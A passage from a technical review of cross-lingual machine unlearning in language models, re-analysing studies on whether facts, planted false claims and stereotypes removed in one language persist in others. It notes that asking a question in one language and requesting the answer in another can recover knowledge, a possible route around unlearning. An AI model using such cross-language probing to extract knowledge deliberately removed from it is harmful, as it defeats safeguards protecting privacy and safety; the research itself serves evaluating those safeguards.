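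They also tried a forget set in 20 languages that included neither English nor any of the eight others, which ranged from Spanish and Hindi to Lingala. It reduced false answers in the three of those 20 languages that they checked, but false answers increased by 30 per cent in English, 25 per cent in the high-resource languages and 117 per cent in the low-resource ones. The low-resource counts started low, so the 117 per cent increase represents relatively few additional false answers. For example, a count of 20 would rise to about 43.

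Lu and Koehn proposed that unlearning teaches the model a shortcut for avoiding the claim in the languages of the forget set, which pushes the claim into other languages without removing it. Hwang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for Qwen2's switch to Chinese. Neither group measured where the lost probability went, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Unlearning in a closely related language is not a reliable substitute for unlearning in the teaching language. Unlearning in Dutch removed 27 of the false answers that the German-taught model gave to German questions, but unlearning in Hindi removed only 3 from the Urdu-taught model. When the claims were taught in simplified Chinese, unlearning in traditional Chinese increased the false answers in low-resource languages.

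The half-and-half remedy therefore requires a developer to know the teaching language. Lu and Koehn suggest finding it with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, where 1 means perfect prediction. For the German false articles, perplexity fell from 2.21 in the original Llama 3 to 1.21 in the model that had learned the claims in German. For the English versions, it fell much less, from 3.92 to 3.18. In the Armenian-taught model, perplexity on the Armenian articles fell from 3.43 to 1.09. This is a clear signal, but the models had trained on those articles. A developer who knows only the claim would have to write the test text and might see a weaker signal. Lu and Koehn add that a forget set in several languages also works if it includes English and the teaching language.

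### Every combination of three languages

Lu and Koehn's results are averages over groups of languages, and each claim concerns an event that the models also knew from English. Xiang and colleagues tested individual language pairs, using facts that the model had not already learned in English. They trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the 200 invented TOFU authors, each in one language (English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish). They then unlearned two authors, or 40 question-answer pairs, from each model in each of the five languages in turn, and asked the questions in all five.

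They repeated the unlearning with five random choices of authors, each time starting from the same taught model. Their margins of error therefore cover chance variation from the choice of authors, but not from the teaching. The main objective was DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. The entailment score runs from 0 to 100.

The most informative part of the results is the score in the teaching language, where the models knew the facts well:

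| Taught and asked in | Before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Unlearning in the language the facts were taught in reduced every score to between 3 and 5. Unlearning in any other language left most of the knowledge in place, except when English was used to unlearn facts from German or Turkish text. English unlearning left 49 of 90 points for German and 44 of 99 for Turkish, each give or take 8. It left 85 of 95 for Russian and all 82 for Chinese.

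The effect depends on which language is used for unlearning. English unlearning lowered scores on German-taught facts by 41 points, but German unlearning lowered scores on English-taught facts by only 17. For Turkish, the two figures are 55 and 16. The average drop on facts taught in the other four languages was 26.5 points for English unlearning, 14 for German, 9 for Russian, 8 for Chinese and 5 for Turkish. Xiang and colleagues attribute the differences to shared scripts, shared language families and the amount of pretraining text, but researchers disagree about which of these traits predicts transfer. The amount of pretraining text does not easily explain the Chinese result. Xiang and colleagues class Chinese with English as a language with much pretraining text, yet unlearning in Chinese had little effect on facts taught in other languages.

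These drops are unlikely to be general damage, because the models retained most of what they had learned about the other authors. Asked in German after English unlearning, the German-taught model lost 41 points on the two forgotten authors and 1 point on the authors it was supposed to keep (the retain set). The Turkish-taught model lost 55 and 2 points respectively. The largest retain-set loss among the single-language models was 11 points, when Xiang and colleagues taught, unlearned and asked in Turkish.

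The Turkish result is also odd because, before unlearning, the Turkish-taught model scored only 11 when asked about the authors in English. English unlearning therefore targeted answers the model could hardly give, yet it removed more than half of what the model could say in Turkish. English unlearning also lowered the score for Turkish-taught facts when Xiang and colleagues used gradient ascent, which does not train refusal, so the drop is probably not just the model learning to refuse questions about two particular names and doing the same in Turkish. The researchers suggest that the model represents the authors in a form shared by several languages, and that unlearning mostly stops it from turning that representation into a sentence. Their measurements inside the model also support this view.

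### Facts with too little carry-over to leak

The most important case for an English-speaking developer is a fact that the model learned and unlearned in English but might still reveal in another language. Qwen2.5-7B is a poor model for testing this because the facts it learned in English carried over only weakly to other languages. After English unlearning, their scores fell from 14 to 10 in Chinese, 11 to 4 in German, 15 to 6 in Russian and 10 to 6 in Turkish.

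Xiang and colleagues do not report a score on this scale for a model retrained without these facts. If such a model scored 10, the share of German-taught knowledge left after English unlearning would be 49 per cent instead of 54, a minor correction. English-taught facts score only 11 in German before unlearning, too close to that assumed baseline for the share left to be meaningful.

Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, is a better test. Xiang and colleagues taught it facts about the authors in English, then unlearned them in English. Its scores fell from 97 to 3 in English, 86 to 13 in German, 47 to 7 in Russian, 31 to 2 in Turkish and 12 to 8 in Chinese. The model had carried almost all the facts over into German, and unlearning removed almost all of them there. Lu and Koehn's results were similar for false claims planted in English, where unlearning removed 94 per cent of the false answers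 in every language. If a model knows a fact only from English text, unlearning it in English seems to remove most of what the model can say about it in other languages.

Xiang and colleagues found the same for the other teaching languages in Gemma. Unlearning in the teaching language left every query language with a score of 19 or lower, and most ended below 10. This conflicts with Lu and Koehn, whose unlearning in the teaching language slightly increased the false answers in English. However, their models were trained on 100 true English articles about each event, and the retain set included further true articles on the same stories. These articles gave the English version of each story support that the fictitious authors in TOFU lacked. The two experiments also differ in model, objective and type of text, so this is only one possible reason for the conflict.

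### How much the size of the leak depends on the model

Unlearning in English also removed far more from Gemma than from Qwen when the facts had been taught in another language. The table gives the score remaining in the teaching language after English unlearning. The starting scores for gradient ascent and NPO are identical to Gemma's, so these runs presumably used the same taught models.

| Taught and asked in | Qwen2.5, DPO | Gemma 2, DPO | Gemma 2, gradient ascent | Gemma 2, NPO |
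|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 44 of 99 | 8 of 91 | 12 of 91 | 31 of 91 |
| German | 49 of 90 | 16 of 95 | 10 of 95 | 41 of 95 |
| Russian | 85 of 95 | 30 of 90 | 18 of 90 | 34 of 90 |
| Chinese | 82 of 82 | 49 of 91 | 12 of 91 | 37 of 91 |

With DPO, both models lost the largest share of facts taught in Turkish, followed by German, Russian and Chinese. The amounts differed greatly, however. After English unlearning, Qwen kept all of its Chinese-taught knowledge, while Gemma kept about half. A finding such as "English unlearning leaves half of the German knowledge" therefore applies to only one model.

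The Gemma figures each come from a single run, and some look erratic. With gradient ascent, unlearning Chinese-taught facts in Chinese removed 40 points, while unlearning them in English removed 79 and in Russian 54. There is no obvious reason why unlearning in the teaching language should remove the least. Gradient ascent can degrade a model generally, as Zhang and colleagues showed, so some of these drops may reflect general damage rather than forgetting. Distinguishing the two would require retain-set scores from the same runs.

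Some scores rose after unlearning. When Xiang and colleagues taught Gemma in Turkish and unlearned in Russian with DPO, its score on German questions about the authors it was meant to forget rose from 18 to 48. When they taught it in English and unlearned in German, its score in Chinese rose from 12 to 32. Lu and Koehn also saw increases with a different model and objective, so it is less likely that all of them are accidents. For Qwen, Xiang and colleagues averaged results over five choices of authors and found no rise above 6 points. A developer who tests only the teaching and unlearning languages would miss an increase in a third language.

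### Asking in one language for an answer in another

Qwen's gain from answering Turkish questions in English was one result of a larger experiment. Before any unlearning, Xiang and colleagues added an instruction to each question for the model to answer only in the language in which it had learned the facts. For example, a German question about an author the model had learned about in English would end with a request for an English answer.

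The score rose for all 20 pairs of languages. The largest gain was 61 points, for German questions about English-taught facts, which scored 11 with German answers and about 72 with English answers, compared with 93 when both question and answer were in English. For the other three query languages, the gain on English-taught facts was between 27 and 30 points. Chinese-taught facts had the smallest gains, between 10 and 12 points.

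A German speaker would have got almost nothing from the model by asking in the ordinary way, but most of the information by asking for a reply in English. Xiang and colleagues measured these gains only before unlearning, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could still use the same request after English unlearning.

Xiang and colleagues then asked whether the gains predict how far forgetting spreads. They reasoned that if German questions can retrieve facts taught in English, unlearning those questions should disturb the facts themselves. For each pair, they compared the gain with the points lost in the teaching language after unlearning in the other language. Turkish-taught facts, for example, gained 33 points when the question was in English and the answer in Turkish, and lost 55 points after English unlearning. Chinese-taught facts gained little and lost no points.

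Across the 20 pairs, the correlation between gains and forgetting is 0.50, or 0.60 when using ranks instead of raw numbers. Both are statistically significant by the usual test, but a correlation of 0.50 means the gains account for only a quarter of the variation in forgetting. The pair with the largest gain is an exception to the pattern, since German questions about facts taught in English gained 61 points, but unlearning in German lowered the score on those facts by only 17 points.

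The correlation depends heavily on two results, the large losses of German- and Turkish-taught facts after English unlearning. Without them it falls to 0.43, which with 18 pairs is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. The test also treats the pairs as independent, although they come from only five taught models. The gain from a change of answer language is therefore a useful hint about where forgetting will spread, but it can't replace testing each language.

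### Planted facts and real ones

These models learned their facts after pretraining, whereas a real person's details reach a model during pretraining, in many wordings and mixed with other text. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the same 4,000 question-answer pairs six times over, and their forget set contained either those pairs or their translations. They cite work suggesting that knowledge from pretraining and knowledge from fine-tuning respond differently to unlearning, but leave the comparison to later research. Lu and Koehn's news articles are more like pretraining text, and their forget set has new wording, but they too added the claims after pretraining.

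This difference could make the experiments understate or overstate the leak. Facts recently learned from a narrow set of sentences may be easier to remove than facts the model has seen thousands of times, so more real knowledge may survive than the experiments suggest. But a fact recently taught in one language has had little time to become linked to other languages, and the low scores of English-taught facts in Qwen's other languages suggest that these links were weak. If the links were stronger, removing a fact in one language might also weaken it more in the others.

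The experiments also cover only a small amount of forgetting. Removing two authors out of 200 is realistic for a privacy request, but removing a publisher's catalogue or a whole field of hazardous knowledge would require much larger changes to the weights. Those changes might carry over more to other languages, or they might just do more damage there. All three models are also small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the contrast between Qwen and Gemma gives little reason to expect a larger model to match either.

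Real facts also seldom exist in only one language. Lu and Koehn acknowledge that a false story usually circulates in several languages, but argue that such a case can be broken down into single-language pieces like theirs. That would work if the pieces were independent, but a model trained on the same claim in German and Russian may draw on each version when recalling the other. Unlearning one version might then leave more of the claim in the model than the single-language results suggest.

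## Experiments on facts taught in many languages and unlearned in one

Models read well-known facts in many languages. To imitate this, experimenters teach a model the same fact in every test language and then make it unlearn the fact in one. Hwang and colleagues did this on a small scale with the profiles that Qwen2 learned in five languages. Because the model starts with a similar score in every language, a low score in any language after unlearning can't simply mean that the model never knew the fact in that language.

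### Two authors taught in ten languages

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used Aya-Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model from Cohere. They used Google Translate to translate the TOFU questions from English into French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. Native speakers checked 100 items per language and suggested only minor stylistic changes.

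The researchers taught Aya all 200 invented authors in all ten languages. They then unlearned two authors (40 questions) using a forget set in a single language, and repeated this for each of the ten. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, gradient difference with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, and NPO. As a reference, they retrained a model on only the other 198 authors.

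Their main score is the probability of the recorded answer, averaged per token, $p(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$. It was between 0.90 and 0.98 in every language before unlearning. The reference scored between 0.08 and 0.13, except in Hindi, where it scored 0.31, possibly because Aya splits Hindi words into more pieces, many of them easy to predict from the piece before.

Farashah and colleagues divide the score after unlearning by the score before, which makes Hindi look leakier than it is. Subtracting the reference first, as in the formula for the share of knowledge left, gives these results for English unlearning:

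| Asked in | Gradient difference | With penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −10% | −10% | 18% |
| French | 16% | 3% | 67% |
| Indonesian | 23% | 11% | 77% |
| Korean | 24% | 14% | 70% |
| Russian | 45% | 33% | 83% |
| Japanese | 56% | 47% | 87% |
| Hebrew | 62% | 51% | 86% |
| Arabic | 65% | 54% | 90% |
| Farsi | 68% | 60% | 94% |
| Hindi | 82% | 72% | 97% |
| Average without English | 49% | 39% | 84% |

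Gradient difference pushed the English answers below the level of a model that never learned them, but about half the knowledge remained in the other nine languages. Across all 90 pairs of different languages, an average of 59 per cent remained.

Farashah and colleagues conclude that the pattern hardly depends on the method, because the three methods' results correlate at 0.77 to 0.92. The table supports this for the order of the languages, which is almost the same in each column, but not for the size of the leak, which a correlation doesn't measure. NPO left about twice as much knowledge in the other languages as either of the other methods did, although it also removed less in English. A fair comparison would stop each method at the same English score.

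Most of the spread was specific to the two authors. After English unlearning with gradient difference, the probability of answers about the other authors fell by 0.05 to 0.10 in the nine other languages. The probability of the forgotten answers fell by 0.72 in French but only 0.12 in Hindi, so general damage could account for nearly half of the drop in Hindi.

Individual facts can also leak in a language where the average leak is small. One of the two authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, won the Prix Goncourt. After English unlearning, Aya's answer to the English question about his awards gave an invented prize, but its answer in French, which had the smallest average leak, still gave the Prix Goncourt.

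Farashah and colleagues use this author to argue that transfer is uneven, because unlearning in French ruined the answer in both languages. Over all 40 questions, however, gradient difference transferred slightly more from English to French than the reverse. English unlearning left 16 per cent in French, and French unlearning left 26 per cent in English. Their example of English and Russian holds for only one method. With the penalty, Russian unlearning left 11 per cent in English and English unlearning left 33 per cent in Russian, but with plain gradient difference the figures are 40 and 45. The largest difference between directions under plain gradient difference is 15 points, for Farsi and Arabic, where Farsi unlearning left 38 per cent in Arabic and Arabic unlearning left 53 per cent in Farsi.

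### Stereotypes spread further than facts

The same researchers also tried to remove stereotypes about nationalities that Aya had already learned. They turned SeeGULL, a collection of such stereotypes, into multiple-choice questions in the ten languages. One question reads "I know a person who is 'wealthy'" and asks for the person's origin. The options are South Korean (the stereotyped answer), three other origins and "Unknown". Unlearning penalised the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown".

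Unlearning in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages with both methods tested. Farashah and colleagues attribute this to representations that the languages share. But the training also rewarded one answer, "Unknown", that fits every question in the set, and a model can learn to choose it without losing any association between wealth and South Korea. The model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions until the researchers added a penalty to prevent this. A general tendency to answer "Unknown" may transfer between languages more easily than the forgetting of a specific fact, such as which prize an author won.

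Japanese changed most, regardless of the language used for unlearning. The model also became markedly worse at predicting ordinary Japanese text, so some of that change may be general damage to its Japanese.

### Forgetting everywhere, or in one language only

Shao and colleagues designed CLLPU to test two requests. The first is to remove a fact in every language. The second is to remove it in one language and keep it in the others, which a developer might want for a legal or cultural reason specific to one place. Shao and colleagues present the second as a test of control and don't claim that it deletes anything.

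The facts come from Wikipedia articles about events after July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, so the model was unlikely to know them already. Each topic to forget is paired with a similar topic to keep. For example, Hurricane Helene is to be forgotten and Hurricane Milton kept. There are 800 matched pairs of facts, 500 for the first goal and 300 for the second. Every fact has one main question and three rewordings, each in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai. With another 8,000 questions for privacy tests, the total is 72,000 questions.

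Shao and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both the forget and retain halves of the pairs in all ten languages. They then unlearned the forget half in one language at a time, using a retain set in that same language, and asked the model questions in all ten. For the first goal, they also trained a reference model on the retain half alone. The second goal has no such reference, because a model that learned a fact in nine languages might carry it over into the tenth.

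Of the six methods, gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO are familiar. SimNPO drops NPO's frozen copy of the model and pushes the answer's average log-probability per token below a fixed margin. The other two methods add BalDRO to NPO and to SimNPO. BalDRO gives extra weight to the facts in each batch that the model has forgotten least.

The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged over the ten unlearning languages. "Same" means the question was in the unlearning language, and "other" means it was in one of the remaining nine.

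| | Forget, same | Forget, other | Keep, same | Keep, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal 1: forget everywhere** | | | | |
| Before unlearning | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Retrained reference | 7 | 7 | 70 | 70 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| NPO | 1 | 3 | 68 | 28 |
| SimNPO | 3 | 7 | 73 | 32 |
| BalDRO-NPO | 2 | 3 | 69 | 26 |
| BalDRO-SimNPO | 3 | 6 | 73 | 31 |
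| **Goal 2: forget in one language** | | | | |
| Before unlearning | 79 | 76 | 79 | 75 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| NPO | 1 | 5 | 72 | 25 |
| SimNPO | 5 | 9 | 78 | 26 |
| BalDRO-NPO | 1 | 6 | 75 | 27 |
| BalDRO-SimNPO | 3 | 9 | 77 | 26 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting spreads too little when the goal is to remove a fact from every language, and too far when the goal is to remove it from one language and leave the others alone. The models behave almost identically in both cases. SimNPO, for example, brings the forgotten facts in the other languages down from 76 per cent to 7 per cent under the first goal and 9 per cent under the second. The first result counts as incomplete forgetting because slightly less remains in the unlearning language, and the second counts as a failure because the other languages were meant to keep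 the facts.

The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two goals. The forget set and the retain set are both in the unlearning language, so scores in other languages are a side effect under either goal. A retain set with the same facts in the other nine languages would at least reward the model for keeping them in those languages, but Shao and colleagues didn't try that.

Comparison with the retrained reference weakens the first half of their conclusion. In the other languages, every method ends at or below the reference's 7 per cent, and the same is true of their other two scores, word overlap and sentence similarity. On average, then, none of the planted knowledge is visibly left in those languages, and the methods overshoot even the first goal.

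Individual pairs of languages can still leak. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, the model scored 0.52 on word overlap when asked in English, compared with 0.77 before unlearning and 0.21 for the reference (both averaged over the ten languages), so roughly half of the knowledge remained. After unlearning in English, it scored 0.01 when asked in Bengali. Leaks like the first do not show up in an average over 90 pairs because the model scores far below the reference in many other pairs.

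The matched neighbouring facts show how much of the forgetting is general damage. After NPO, the model kept nearly all of these facts in the unlearning language, but its score on them in the other languages fell from 70 to 28 per cent. A retain set in one language evidently gives little protection in others. When Arabic was the unlearning language under the second goal, NPO's word-overlap score for the neighbouring facts was 0.60 in Arabic and 0.03 elsewhere. General ability also declined under the first goal, with accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading test with four options per question, falling from 81 per cent to between 53 and 72 per cent.

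English was an exception. For the runs that unlearned in English, Shao and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, which gives these scores averaged over the other nine languages:

| | Forgotten facts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal 1** | | |
| Before unlearning | 77% | 77% |
| Retrained reference | 13% | 77% |
| NPO | 4% | 60% |
| BalDRO-NPO | 5% | 66% |
| **Goal 2** | | |
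| Before unlearning | 85% | 79% |
| NPO | 11% | 74% |
| BalDRO-NPO | 8% | 79% |

In the last row, unlearning in English removed most of the target facts in nine other languages but left neighbouring facts untouched, so general damage to the model can't explain the loss. The result covers few events, because the second goal's 30 topic pairs are divided among ten languages.

The loss also extended to reworded questions. Shao and colleagues trained only on the main questions, but scores on reworded questions about the forgotten facts stayed within four points of scores on the main ones. Asking for a reply in another language had worked well on Qwen before unlearning, but it generally didn't help here. Under the first goal, average word overlap fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It also fell for the neighbouring facts, so part of the drop comes from the difficulty of answering in a different language from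 the question.

### Why Aya kept half and Llama almost nothing

After unlearning only in English, Aya retained about half of the knowledge in its other languages, while Llama did worse in its other languages than a model that had never learned the facts.

Aya was scored on the probability it gave to a recorded sentence, whereas Llama had to write an answer. After English unlearning with gradient difference, Aya's probability per token in Arabic was 0.63. At that rate, it would produce the exact wording of a 20-token answer about once in 10,000 attempts, compared with about 15 in 100 before unlearning. Aya may therefore have given fewer right answers than "65 per cent left" suggests, though the Prix Goncourt answer shows that it could still give some.

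Language confusion could have the opposite effect. Aya tended to answer in English after unlearning facts in Indonesian with gradient difference, but its score counts only the recorded Indonesian sentence.

The forget sets also differed in size. Aya's contained 40 of 4,000 questions, while Llama's, under the first goal, contained 500 facts, with another 500 to be kept. Llama's task probably requires larger changes to the weights, and the heavy losses among neighbouring facts suggest that the changes were large. Nobody has yet run both forget sets on both models, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the models.

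### Do low-resource languages leak most?

Experiments on facts taught in one language give this claim some support. Lu and Koehn found that unlearning such facts in English worked well for questions in high-resource languages and poorly for questions in other languages. Facts taught equally in all languages provide a better test of the claim.

Farashah and colleagues place their languages on a published scale from 0 to 5, with 5 for languages with the most text and other resources. For each language, the table gives the share of knowledge left after gradient difference, first with that language as the query language and then with it as the unlearning language. Both figures are averages over the other nine languages.

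| Language | Resource class | Left in this language | Left in the others after unlearning in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 50% | 49% |
| French | 5 | 50% | 52% |
| Japanese | 5 | 61% | 66% |
| Arabic | 5 | 63% | 69% |
| Korean | 4 | 53% | 53% |
| Russian | 4 | 59% | 57% |
| Farsi | 4 | 64% | 60% |
| Indonesian | 3 | 51% | 52% |
| Hebrew | 3 | 66% | 63% |
| Hindi | 3 | 75% | 73% |

When grouped by query language, leakage averages 56 per cent for the top class, 59 for the middle and 64 for the bottom. This small trend comes from Hindi, without which the bottom class would average 59, the same as the middle. Indonesian leaks about as little as English, and Arabic leaks more than Korean or Russian. The last column shows no clear trend either, since Arabic and Japanese are among the three languages whose unlearning spreads least.

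Hindi also stood out in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, where Lizzo and Heck used a different translation of TOFU. After English unlearning, Llama 3 passed their test for forgetting in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi, with a p-value of 0.04 against a threshold of 0.1. With 400 questions, the p-values correspond to gaps from the reference of about 0.10 in Hindi and 0.07 in English, both down from about 0.3, so most of the forgetting carried over to Hindi. In Aya 23, an earlier Aya model, Hindi also narrowly failed, but so did Chinese, which has far more training text.

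In *μ²-Bench*, a later benchmark from the group that studied Qwen2's language confusion, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught and unlearned invented profiles in four languages and asked about them in four others, two high-resource and two low-resource. They report the fall in score as a percentage of the score before unlearning. For the smallest forget set, two models, two sets of languages and four methods give 16 comparisons between high- and low-resource languages. By a judge's verdicts, knowledge fell further in the high-resource languages in eight comparisons and in the low-resource languages in the other eight. By the probability of the right answer, the split was seven to nine. This evidence is limited, because the low-resource languages were always Latvian and Urdu and the percentages don't account for guessing, but it suggests that any general effect is small.

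These experiments leave open what happens in languages with very little text. The lowest class in Farashah and colleagues' test still includes Hindi. According to figures that Choi and colleagues compiled, the training data of XGLM, an older multilingual model, had 27 gigabytes of Hindi, compared with 3 of Swahili and 0.35 of Basque. CLLPU does cover Swahili and Bengali, but its clearest reported leak is to questions in English after unlearning in Bengali, not the reverse.

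### What predicts where forgetting spreads

Lu and Koehn attribute transfer mainly to the amount of training data, and Xiang and colleagues add shared script and language family as factors. Farashah and colleagues say that similar syntax best predicts transfer.

For that last claim, Farashah and colleagues correlated three measures of language distance in URIEL, a database of language features, with the amount of forgetting for the 90 pairs of different languages. Syntactic distance had correlations of 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the method. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.30 for inventory distance, which compares the sets of speech sounds that languages use, and 0.12 to 0.17 for phonological distance.

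Syntactic distance had the strongest correlation of the three measures, but it accounts for only 12 to 16 per cent of the variation, and the comparison didn't include script, family or the amount of training data. Its lead over inventory distance is also uncertain. Even if all 90 pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.35 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.52. The pairs aren't independent, because they come from only ten unlearned models per method and every distance appears twice, once in each direction. Speech sounds are also unlikely to matter directly to a model that reads only text, so inventory distance may simply reflect family ties or long contact between languages. Syntactic distance may partly reflect these too.

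Farashah and colleagues' results for individual pairs give some support to more than one explanation:

- **Script.** English, French and Indonesian are the only three of the ten languages that use the Latin alphabet. Among them, gradient difference left an average of 22 per cent of the knowledge, compared with 62 per cent for all other pairs. With NPO the figures are 74 and 91 per cent.
- **Family.** Indonesian is unrelated to English, yet it lost far more after English unlearning than Russian, Farsi or Hindi, which are related to English. Arabic lost more after unlearning in Farsi, which shares its script, than in Hebrew, which belongs to its family. That held for all three methods. Family seems to matter less than script here, although Farsi also has many Arabic loanwords.
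- **Syntax.** Unlearning in Hindi had most effect on Japanese, Korean and Farsi, again with all three methods. These languages normally put the verb at the end of the sentence, as Hindi does, but each is written differently from Hindi and only Farsi is related to it.
- **Amount of data.** English unlearning spread furthest on average, but Japanese and Arabic, in the same resource class, were near the bottom.

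None of these explanations accounts for English and Korean. The two languages differ in script, language family and word order, yet unlearning in either one left less than a quarter of the knowledge intact in the other.

Language distance, shared script and shared family are the same from Bengali to English as from English to Bengali, so none of them alone can explain why Llama kept about half of its knowledge in one direction and none in the other. The explanation must involve something that differs between the two languages or the two runs, such as the amount of training text or how well each unlearning run happened to work. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show whether the difference is stable.

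To isolate the effect of script, an experimenter can write the same language in two scripts, as Lizzo and Heck did with romanized Hindi and Chinese. This keeps language family and syntax fixed, but the model has probably seen much less Hindi in Latin letters than in Devanagari, so the amount of training data changes along with the script.

Isolating the effect of the amount of training data requires comparing the same languages in models with different training mixes. According to Choi and colleagues' figures, XGLM was trained on about nine times as much Swahili as Basque, while BLOOM, another older multilingual model, was trained on about ten times as much Basque as Swahili. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, and comparing the same pair in both models holds grammar and ancestry constant. If the amount of data drives transfer, the language that loses more after English unlearning should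 differ between the two models. XGLM and BLOOM also differ in other ways, so the cleanest test would train two otherwise identical models with the proportions of Swahili and Basque reversed.

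## Unlearning with forget sets in several languages

Forgetting spreads unevenly between languages, so a developer may prefer to translate the forget set and unlearn every version at once. Lu and Koehn removed nearly all their planted false answers this way, but they knew which language to add to English. A model may have learned a real fact in dozens of languages, and the developer will seldom have a full list. A translated forget set may therefore work in the languages it includes but fail in held-out languages or in teaching languages that the developer missed.

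### The first study and its data

Choi and colleagues describe their study as the first on unlearning in multilingual models. They used two families of open models, XGLM (564 million and 2.9 billion weights) and BLOOM (560 million and 3 billion), as released, without planting facts in them. Their first forget set has 32 sentences in ten languages from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark. Besides English, the languages are five high-resource ones (French, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Vietnamese) and four low-resource ones (Basque, Urdu, Telugu and Swahili). The second set has 32 facts in nine languages from BMLAMA-53, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements such as "Paris is the capital of ...".

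For the sentences, they measured memorization accuracy, the share of tokens that match the model's first choice given the preceding text. For the facts, they counted how often the model ranked the right answer first.

They first applied unlearning to BLOOM using only the English sentences. Memorization accuracy in the other languages did not fall much, although they show this only in a graph for one model.

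The forget sentences are a poor test of whether memorised text survives unlearning, because the models show no sign of having memorised them. Before unlearning, BLOOM-3B predicted 35.8 per cent of the tokens in the English forget sentences and 36.6 per cent in other English sentences from the same benchmark. A model retrained without the forget sentences would probably score about the same on them, so there was little specific knowledge to remove. The experiment tests whether training can make chosen sentences hard to predict in ten languages.

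The facts are closer to what a real deletion request would cover. BLOOM-3B answered half of them correctly in English and 9 to 31 per cent in the other languages. Nobody had planted these facts, so the model must have learned them in pretraining or guessed the answers.

### How the method treats strong and weak languages

LingTea, a method from Choi and colleagues, picks one of the languages at random for each forget sentence and applies gradient ascent to the sentence in that language. It also picks a random language for each retain sentence, and alternates between forget and retain updates.

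The retain updates combine two ways of preserving knowledge. In the first, the model copies the predictions of a frozen teacher, which is the model as it stood before unlearning. In the second, it trains on the retain text in the ordinary way. In the notation used for the earlier objectives, with losses now covering every token of a text,

$$L = -L_F + \lambda\,\bigl[\kappa\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta) + (1-\kappa)\,L_R\bigr],$$

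where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the teacher's and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the retain part. The weight $\kappa$ is the average probability that the teacher gives to the actual tokens of the retain sentence:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\theta_0}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the teacher gives the four tokens of an English sentence probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Then $\kappa$ is 0.3, and copying the teacher gets 30 per cent of the weight. For a Swahili sentence with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, copying gets only 10 per cent. The reasoning is that if the teacher predicts Swahili poorly, the model should learn from the text instead.

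The model's competence therefore affects only how the method preserves knowledge, since the forget term treats all languages alike. The method weights each sentence rather than each language, so an unusual English sentence can get a lower $\kappa$ than an easy Swahili one. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* describes the method as using language-specific adapters, but the method adds no new parts to the model.

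Ordinary training probably gets most of the weight in every language. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, $\kappa$ cannot on average exceed the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. For BLOOM-3B, this share is 37 per cent in English and 27 per cent in the low-resource languages. Ordinary training may also explain why some scores on material outside the forget set improved. For example, BLOOM-3B's accuracy on facts outside the set rose from 27 to 32 per cent in the high-resource languages.

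### Results in the languages of the forget set

The table gives the memorization accuracy, in per cent, of BLOOM-3B after unlearning in all ten languages. The last row gives the results of unlearning one language at a time. "Other" means sentences outside the forget set.

| | Forget, English | Forget, high-resource | Forget, low-resource | Other, English | Other, high-resource | Other, low-resource |
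|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 35.8 | 35.1 | 27.2 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Gradient difference | 25.5 | 24.1 | 15.0 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 25.2 |
| Gradient ascent, copying the teacher | 21.3 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 35.5 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| LingTea | 17.8 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 24.9 |
| LingTea, one language at a time | 13.8 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 26.9 |

The second and third rows correspond to fixing $\kappa$ at 0 and at 1. LingTea made the English sentences hardest to predict, but gradient difference did better in the low-resource languages, where the adaptive weight might seem most useful. The same happened with XGLM-2.9B. LingTea's clearer benefit is that it does less harm to other text. XGLM-2.9B's perplexity on other low-resource sentences rose from 99 to 6,934 after gradient difference and to 173 after LingTea.

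The last row is the closest that Choi and colleagues come to varying the number of forget languages. Unlearning ten languages together removed less from each language than unlearning that language alone. Random sampling keeps training about as long as for a single language, but each language gets only about a tenth of the updates.

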